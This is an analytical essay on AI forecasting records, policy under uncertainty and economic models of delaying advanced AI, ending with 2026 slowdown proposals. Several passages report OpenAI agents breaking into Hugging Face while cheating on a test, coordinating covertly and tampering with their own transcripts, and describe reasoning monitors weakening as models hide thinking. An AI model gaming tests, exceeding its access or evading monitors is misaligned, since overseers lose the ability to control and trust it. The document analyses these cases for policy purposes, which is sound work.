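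Some policies do more harm than others if the forecast behind them is wrong. A government that lets its officials use better AI tools, or shortens the notice period for urgent meetings, loses little if AI turns out to spread as slowly as electricity did. But if it waits for growth statistics to confirm a new era, it may act years too late.

Mistakes with exceptional powers do much more harm, so these powers need a better trigger than an announcement that a new era has begun. A legislature could avoid having to decide whether the singularity has begun by tying such a power to something auditors can measure, such as the share of AI research that AI does without close supervision. The power could also lapse after a year or two unless the legislature votes to renew it.

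## How well AI progress has been predicted, and what humility requires

Deciding which policies can wait requires some idea of how far to trust AI forecasts. Most of the important forecasts are about years still to come, but enough shorter-range ones can now be checked to show that forecasters have made large errors, both overestimating and underestimating progress.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute scored the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers.

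Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

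An event with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 tries, so one such miss proves little. Four misses in the same direction are harder to explain as bad luck. Better language models helped with all four results, so they were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about one in 500. However closely the results were linked, the chance of all four cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one, which is only 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

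The experts came closer on AI, perhaps only because experts expect more from technology in their own fields. On climate technology, the same optimism made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

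Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. This is a good reason to start from trends, but it is weak evidence against a take-off. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and neither rule could predict a break in a trend.

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on long-run risk deserved more trust. It found almost no correlation between the two, so people who were more worried about long-run risk had no better a record than those who were less worried, and no worse. More questions can be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

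### AI 2027 and its grades

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues describe an AI take-off in detail, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence within the year 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. They included enough numbers for anyone to check their forecasts.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project checked its own scenario and estimated that real progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on a standard coding benchmark would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the real figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The group had also overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers when the scenario began.

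The 65% is an average across categories. The group preferred this to averaging the predictions individually because seven of the fifteen were about compute. Taken individually, the predictions give a more flattering mean of 75% and median of 84%.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the grade had risen to between 70% and 90% by August. Some of the rise may have come about because they stopped grading old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. They also admitted some clear misses. The scenario described China merging its AI projects into one, which had not happened, and one survey showed no growth in public attention to AI.

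In the same update, they forecast when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

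These three people built a model together and discuss the same data, yet their 90% dates are up to forty years apart. Kokotajlo's median had also moved, from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 by April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Within a week of METR publishing its findings about Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had given this only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group now also sees a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately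 slows development much.

They infer from METR's report that AI is speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario gives a higher figure, 1.9 by the end of 2026, but that covers only software research. If software provides between half and two-thirds of all progress, a 1.9-fold speed-up in software makes overall progress about 1.5 or 1.6 times as fast, which is below 1.7.

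The same group found that progress was behind its scenario in August and ahead of it in November. Under its most aggressive model, a speed-up of 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance, so either the model or the estimate of 1.7 could be badly wrong. If the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one, the low end of METR's range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but these too rely heavily on recent data from one company.

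Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He thinks much of the revision was overdue, since the companies had been describing their pace for months. He also thinks some people are now overreacting.

### Predictions that came late

AI has a long history of overconfident forecasts. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Hinton was more accurate about AI's ability to read scans than about how hospitals would use it.

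AI revenue has also been hard to predict. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay sketched AI revenue running at about $100 billion a year. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) puts the figure for March 2026 at about $60 billion, even by the most generous count. But participants in a survey about 2025 underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. Their forecast for a coding benchmark was too high: they expected a score of 88% at the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%.

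Predictions about AI have not been wrong in a consistent direction. People underestimated what AI could do at the Olympiad and overestimated how soon it would matter in radiology, but respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated what AI could do and underestimated how soon it would matter.

### Humility about forecasts

Humility about forecasts means giving a range, stating the forecast's assumptions and checking it afterwards. By this standard, Kokotajlo and colleagues have been unusually humble for people with such bold views. A wide range is not enough, because a forecast that AGI could come at any time in the next century can hardly be wrong but doesn't help a government plan.

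Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts as military planners use scenarios. Planners decide how to respond to an invasion without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues also want governments to name in advance the evidence that would change their plans, and to match each policy to its own kind of evidence. For example, help for workers can depend on changes in the labour market, while security measures should depend on what AI can do. One of their triggers is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The share was 26% in August on Anthropic's own measure, which may not be equivalent.

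### Humility about control

The people who build AI are also unsure how it works. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed" (quoted in The AI Downside, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'*, 2026). Developers choose a simple goal and let a computer adjust the model trillions of times to meet it, then have to study the result much as neuroscientists study a brain. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people.

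Pachocki says that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how such systems will behave in new situations. According to 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！*, he sees weaknesses in both of the main ways to teach them good behaviour. Rewarding good behaviour works in situations like those used in training, but can fail elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but still broke into the company's systems. Developers can also rely on the idea of decent conduct that a model picks up from human writing, but under heavy training on hard problems, the model may learn to find excuses for ignoring it.

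OpenAI's main safeguard has been to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The company rewards the model only for its answer, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning. Pachocki concedes that this safeguard is becoming less reliable, partly because stronger models can do more thinking without writing it down and are better at manipulating what they do write. He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

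This admission deserves some weight because it is awkward for his employer. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on the same day that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked.

A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), replies that a system can be hard to interpret without being impossible to control, because people choose the data and the training goal and can switch the training off. It argues that Pachocki turns a gap in present knowledge into a claim that AI is unknowable in principle. It also calls his plan to solve alignment with an automated AI researcher odd, since he would not understand that researcher either.

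The reply is right that control does not always require understanding. Doctors used aspirin safely for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen what it did in many patients. But that kind of trust depends on new cases resembling old ones. OpenAI controlled the data, the goal and the off switch, and its agents still attacked another company before anyone used the switch. Pachocki's ignorance matters much less for a model that suggests film titles than for a system that faces unfamiliar situations and could do lasting harm with a single failure.

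### Humility about who decides

Better forecasts and safer models would not settle who should decide what AI is for. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and society, addressed this kind of question in her 2003 essay *Technologies of Humility*. She argued that governments rely too much on methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, which make a problem look manageable by leaving out whatever experts cannot measure. She wanted governments to keep these methods but also consider four subjects on which ordinary citizens have something to contribute.

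**Framing** concerns what the problem is and what purpose a technology serves. Asking "When will AGI arrive?" leads to very different policies than asking "What do we want AI to do?", and only forecasters have much to add to the first question.

**Vulnerability** concerns who could get hurt and why some people are more exposed than others. An estimate of the average risk from AI-assisted hacking would miss the difference between a bank with a large security team and a rural hospital with none.

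**Distribution** concerns how benefits and burdens are shared. The profits from a data centre may go to distant shareholders, while its neighbours live with the construction and the demand for power. The Chinese commentary cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre built locally.

Learning from experience is hard because people can draw different lessons from it. For example, a sceptic can read the 65% grade for *AI 2027* as proof that the scenario was hype, while a believer can read it as a delay of a year or two.

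Jasanoff's case does not depend on the public being good at prediction. In the 2022 tournament, a sample of educated members of the public did about as well as the bottom 3% of participants, but forecasting skill gives nobody special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. Public deliberation takes months or years, and a fast take-off might not leave that much time. That is a reason to start early, before companies have settled the questions by default.

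### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, which about a hundred experts wrote with Yoshua Bengio as chair, calls the basic problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". If they act early on limited evidence, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may come too late to prevent the harm.

Waiting is safe only if the time between convincing evidence and serious harm is longer than the time needed to respond. Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law and hire inspectors. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, the government could wait for clear signs of harm and still have years to spare. If three years of AI progress happened in one, models would make six years of progress while the government prepared. The *Report* describes ways to ease the dilemma, such as agreeing in advance on safeguards that take effect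 when tests find a dangerous ability, or requiring developers to show that a model is safe before they release it.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. He believes that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He uses the figure, which he does not claim is precise, to express that several fundamental debates remain open. He wants a pause now because he expects those debates to stay open until it is too late to change course.

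Research on those debates gives him some support. Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists about extinction disagree mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and present facts cannot easily settle those disagreements. An earlier project brought opposing experts together for months, but their views hardly converged.

But Irving's claim is itself a forecast, and it seems stronger for some questions than for others. METR's access to one company changed several prominent forecasts of speed within days. More measurements of that kind could narrow the dispute over speed well before a crisis. It is harder to test in advance whether a much smarter system would stay under control, because only weaker systems are available to test.

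The 50% is also not a neutral way to express ignorance. Irving writes that survival depends on AI's abilities, its motives and what people do. Someone who knows nothing about these three factors might give each an independent one-in-two chance of going badly, but the risk of disaster would then be one in eight if all three had to go badly and seven in eight if any one were enough.

### When humility favours caution

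Admitting uncertainty can strengthen or weaken the case for caution. Suppose society can cope with AI progress at up to 2.5 times its old pace. Someone who is sure the pace will double expects no trouble. If they admit that it is equally likely to stay the same or triple, their average forecast doesn't change, but the chance of trouble rises from zero to one half. For someone who is sure the pace will triple, admitting that it is equally likely to stay the same or increase fivefold lowers the chance of trouble from certainty to one half.

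Humility therefore counts equally against the certainty that superintelligence will kill us and the opposite certainty, which the science writer Philip Ball expresses in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

Uncertainty about the pace of AI progress favours caution most clearly where a precaution is cheap and slow to set up, and where the harm would be permanent. A government that started today and needed three years to build up an inspectorate would finish in late 2029. Lifland's August forecast gives an almost even chance that AI will have automated coding by then. If the forecast proved too early, the government would have paid some salaries unnecessarily.

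Lifland also left a one-in-ten chance that AI would not automate coding until after October 2070. That possibility is a reason to avoid rules that are burdensome every year. A strict limit on AI introduced now to prepare for automated coding could stay in force for more than forty years and block useful products throughout. His more recent forecasts give earlier dates, but anyone who takes the wide range seriously has to consider both the early and late dates. Such a rule needs an expiry date or a measurable trigger.

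People who doubt their forecasts of AI should also doubt their forecasts of how regulation will affect it. A limit in one country could slow its most careful companies and leave less careful ones ahead. The Chinese commentary argues that a general slowdown would preserve the lead of whoever is ahead, and urges China to keep its own pace. If other governments reason the same way, a limit in only one country may have serious drawbacks and reduce the danger very little.

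Not knowing whether we can control AI is a stronger reason for caution than not knowing how soon it will advance, because companies choose when to put a system to work. AI might become able to automate research in 2027 or in 2037, and that uncertainty is a reason to prepare for both. But a company that doesn't know whether a model will follow its instructions has reason not to let it train its successor unsupervised, whatever the year.

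## Weighing caution against the cost of delay

People who want to slow AI down often appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should guard against a serious harm before science has established that it will happen. Opponents reply that delay also does harm, because people die every day of diseases that more advanced AI might cure. Economists and philosophers have modeled both arguments, making it easier to see which assumptions the case for or against delay depends on.

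### The precautionary principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not put off cost-effective precautions merely because the science is uncertain. This is a weak form of the principle because it doesn't require anyone to prove that a technology is safe. Almost everyone in the AI debate could accept it, and it supports cheap measures such as making companies report how much of their research AI does. It can't settle whether to slow AI down, because people disagree about whether a slowdown would be cost-effective.

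The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public. A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists took this position in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998. It also covers harms that are neither serious nor irreversible, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*. Under such a rule, no company could train a more capable model until it had shown that the model would be safe.

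Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against creating risks forbids them all. A ban on advanced AI could lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and might leave the technology to developers who ignore the ban. The strong principle, applied consistently, would therefore forbid both the AI and the ban.

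Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they look at some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, worry more about unfamiliar dangers than familiar ones, and forget that regulation has side effects. Deaths from cancer are familiar and part of the status quo, so they are easy to leave out when thinking about AI. This warning is fair, but it doesn't show that the danger from AI is small, and Sunstein accepts that it can make sense to spend a lot to prevent an unlikely disaster.

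The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied to objections of this kind in 2006 by limiting the principle to certain cases. He called his version the "Rawlsian Core" principle, as Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) note in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*. The name refers to John Rawls, who described when it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner's version applies only when the threat is realistic, there are no reliable probabilities, the riskier options have outcomes that people could not accept, and people care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.

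AI seems to meet most of these conditions. Loss of control is a realistic threat. Chan and colleagues report that about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face incident, coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Nobody has reliable probabilities for a catastrophe, and hardly anyone would find human extinction acceptable.

The condition about gains is much harder to meet. A healthy person in a rich country may care little about what AI could add to their life, but someone with a fatal illness may care about almost nothing else. The principle also requires caution to guarantee a tolerable minimum, and one country's decision to stop guarantees very little if others continue. Gardiner's principle is therefore a poor argument for never building advanced AI, but a better one against letting a model train its successor unsupervised this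 year, because refusing that would only delay the benefits.

Two people who agree about the probabilities could still disagree about how cautious to be. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes. One is that people who cannot assign precise probabilities should decide as if the unfavourable probabilities were true. The other is that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when the probabilities are known. Better evidence about AI would weaken only the first reason.

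### Option value

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a different argument for waiting. They considered whether to develop a natural area, such as a valley. A government that preserves the valley can still develop it later, but it can't undo development. If better information may arrive, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, called option value, even for a government that isn't especially averse to risk.

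Suppose that building a powerful AI system has a 90% chance of a benefit worth 100 and a 10% chance of a disaster worth −200. Building now is worth:

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70

Waiting lowers the payoff by 5. If the developers learn whether the system is safe while they wait, they build it only if it is, and the expected payoff is 90 − 5 = 85. If they learn nothing, they build it anyway, and the expected payoff is 70 − 5 = 65. When the chance of learning the truth is p, waiting is therefore worth 65 + 20p, which is more than the 70 expected from building immediately only if p is above one in four.

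More generally, if the system is worth building on present evidence, waiting for information pays when:

p > cost of waiting / (probability of disaster × loss from disaster)

At a 5% risk of disaster, waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of learning exceeded one in two, but at a 20% risk, a chance above one in eight would be enough. If developers could switch off a bad system and lose only 20, waiting would not be worthwhile at a 10% risk, because even perfect information would prevent an average loss of 2, less than the 5 lost by waiting.

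Option value therefore supports delay only if people learn something from the wait and act on it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks extra time has only recently become useful, because earlier models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

A safety test can be useful even if it misses most dangerous systems. In the example, a test that never failed a safe system would be worth running if it caught just over a quarter of the dangerous ones. If false alarms led developers to abandon 5% of safe systems for good, the test would have to catch nearly half of the dangerous ones.

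Waiting may also make the system safer. If a year of safety work halved the risk to 5%, waiting would be worth 80 even if nobody learned which kind of system they had.

Delay can have irreversible effects too, since people who die during the wait can't benefit from later cures. Governments can keep some options open without slowing AI. *Radical Optionality* argues that they should build their capacity to regulate now, because doing so is justified whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

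### Slower adoption when harm cannot be undone

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to the spread of a new technology. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to remove chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

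Society doesn't know at first whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it more confident that none will. In the paper's numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Under the paper's learning rule, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. The example also assumes that damage in a sector is between one and five times its output, and that half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back.

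The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm, spread the new technology slowly at first, and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8%.

In this model, a more capable technology should take longer to spread, because it does more damage when people misuse it and because its future benefits are so large that a few years' delay matters little compared with avoiding a disaster. This effect takes time to appear. Under the model's adoption rule, the first sectors should adopt the faster-improving technology after about 9 years and the slower-improving one after about 18. But by year 30, about 14% of sectors should be using the faster one and 29% the slower one.

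Firms left to themselves adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use according to the danger in each sector, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the evidence improves. The economist Joshua Gans finds in his model that holding firms liable after harm occurs works better than restricting them in advance in many scenarios. Liability seems the better approach for harms that a firm can pay for, but it is little use after a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to pay.

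The figures of 40 and 60 years are a poor guide to a take-off. The model requires growth to stay below the discount rate of 4%, so it can't represent an economy growing by 15% a year. It also assumes that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly from use, trying AI in a few sectors early could be better than waiting, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge. Where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, their surprising result reverses, and faster improvement favours faster adoption.

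The model also does not cover accidents inside an AI company. A system that escaped during testing could do harm before any sector had adopted it.

### How much risk growth is worth

Acemoglu and Lensman measure harm as lost output, which is a doubtful way to measure the harm of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, who developed the growth equation, asks directly how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth.

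In Jones's simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. He says he made up the 1% for illustration. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times annual consumption per person, so a 1% risk of losing it is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The 10% gain is larger, so people should use the AI. At a 2% risk, the expected loss would equal 12% of consumption, and they should stop at once.

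As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. With a 1% risk, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number, γ (gamma). When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2.

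If γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total risk of 4%. The two cases assume the same AI and differ only in how much people value being very rich.

Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction when people first use the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100. The table shows the largest risk worth taking for each of three possible benefits.

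| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. With γ at 2, if a year of life today has a value of 6, no amount of wealth can raise that value above 7.

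Longer lives make much more difference. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years, and the extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones points out that lower mortality is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both change a person's chance of being alive. Economists mostly use values of γ above 1, so the case for accepting a large risk depends mainly on medical gains rather than wealth.

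That result assumes that the death rate would otherwise stay at 1% for ever. If ordinary research would have halved it in fifty years anyway, AI's only benefit would be to halve it sooner, so the acceptable risk would be lower.

Caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. Part of this rise comes from faster population growth. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

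These figures compare using AI now with never using it. If people can use it later, most future generations would still get the longer lives, and only those who died during the wait would miss them. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety work reduces the risk. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends Jones's model to include pauses. A coding error initially hid some cases in which a pause was the best choice, and Houlden published a correction in August 2025.

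### Lives lost to delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent most of these deaths, each year of delay could lead to tens of millions of deaths. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delay matters even if clinical trials are slow. If a cure takes ten years to reach patients after the AI arrives, delaying the AI by a year still delays the cure by a year.

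Bostrom (2026) makes the fullest version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that may kill them, but who will die of the disease without it. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe.

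Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that medicine from a safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

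Choosing between now and never is too simple, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety work keeps lowering the risk. His formula for the best waiting time is:

t = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which it falls. The yearly risk of death is m₀ (1 in 40) before superintelligence and m₁ (1 in 1,400) afterwards. If the result is negative, the best time is now. The table shows some of his results.

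| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The yearly fall is a percentage of the current risk, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate. If it falls quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls, waiting achieves little.

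The best time to launch superintelligence also depends on how people value their own future. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best time is now. If people discount future years by 3%, the best time is 29 years from now, but if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it is now again. If each additional year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before, the best time is 4.4 years from now.

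Bostrom thinks safety research would speed up once researchers had the finished system to study, so a pause just before deployment would achieve more than an earlier one. He sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This policy favours speed less than the 97% figure suggests. In one version, where the system could launch today, the best pause is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20% and 6.3 years if it is 80%. Adding safety tests lengthens the average wait in some of his scenarios and shortens it in others.

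One of Bostrom's simplifications, a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death, greatly overstates the harm of short delays. The real death rate is about 0.75%, because most people alive today are decades from the age at which they are likely to die. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the real death rate in his formula changes the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but still far longer than eight months.

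The surgical comparison also leaves out consent, since a patient decides about their own life, while whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour launching sooner.

Counting people's own remaining years also leaves out other things many of them want, such as good lives for their children and the survival of the world. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems". In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

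Bostrom limits the paper to the interests of people alive today and says it does not by itself support any policy. In 2003 he argued that when future generations count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

### When the less careful take the lead

A delay may also change who builds the technology. Amodei warns that not building it could leave AI to authoritarian powers, and Bostrom expects that a pause could push the work underground or towards less scrupulous developers.

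This can cancel the value of waiting. In the earlier example, building now is worth 70. Suppose that waiting is certain to reveal the truth, but there is a 30% chance that a careless rival builds a system first, with a 20% risk of disaster. The rival's system is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 to the world. Waiting is then worth:

0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 − 5 = 70

So the careful developer gains nothing by waiting, and would do better to build now if the rival were even slightly more likely to finish first.

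The argument is weaker if hurrying makes the careful developer careless too. If racing doubled that developer's risk to 20%, building now would be worth only 40. Each developer can also regard the others as careless, and if they all hurry for that reason, they create the race each wanted to avoid.

A pause could go wrong even without a rival. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends. A temporary ban might become permanent, or enforcing it might require a dangerous amount of state power. These are good reasons to prefer a short pause with a clear end, but they don't show that every pause would fail.

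Developers may also accept more risk than is good for humanity. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who care about their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, because they could lead such actors to launch AGI sooner.

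### What changes the verdict

A simple count of deaths shows how the main inputs interact. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent all 62 million deaths a year, a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people, and the only choice is whether to launch now or in a year.

| Risk now | Risk in a year | Expected deaths if launched now | Expected deaths if launched in a year | Better for people alive today |
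|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 82 million | 135 million | Launch now |
| 10% | 9.9% | 820 million | 868 million | Launch now |
| 10% | 9% | 820 million | 794 million | Wait |
| 50% | 49.5% | 4,100 million | 4,090 million | Wait |

If the risk is 10%, waiting a year is justified if the year of safety work removes a tenth of that risk, but not if it removes only a hundredth. If the risk is 50%, removing a hundredth of it is just enough to justify waiting.

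Counting future people can change both verdicts from launching now to waiting. In those two cases, a year's wait reduces the chance of extinction by only 0.1 percentage points. But that reduction justifies the wait if about 50 billion future lives depend on human survival and count equally. At today's birth rate, 50 billion people would be born in roughly four centuries.

The conclusion can reverse again if waiting is dangerous in other ways. If each year without superintelligence brought a 0.1% chance of extinction from a war or an engineered disease that superintelligence would have prevented, that risk would cancel the safety gained by waiting, no matter how many future people are counted.

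The harm from delay also depends on what governments delay. The table assumes that all the medical benefits have to wait for superintelligence, but a limit on the most capable general systems could leave companies free to use existing AI to develop drugs. The more cures that weaker or more specialised systems can deliver, the fewer deaths a delay would cause. How much a year of safety work would reduce the risk matters at least as much, and nobody has measured it.

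## Press ahead, pace or stop: the proposals of 2026

On 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for AI development to slow down, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Two days later, President Trump called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*. Other critics thought a slowdown was far too little and wanted the companies to stop.

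### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asks companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. They would continue training models, and he expects progress to "still seem fast".

Amodei gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. METR's findings about Anthropic later supported this. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The attack did little damage, but he fears that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with similar flaws could take over computers across the internet. Anyone can check this forecast by September 2027, although a year without such an attack would prove little if companies had fixed the flaws by then.

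In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, so using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models cheat and deceive, so researchers can learn from them. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on safety.

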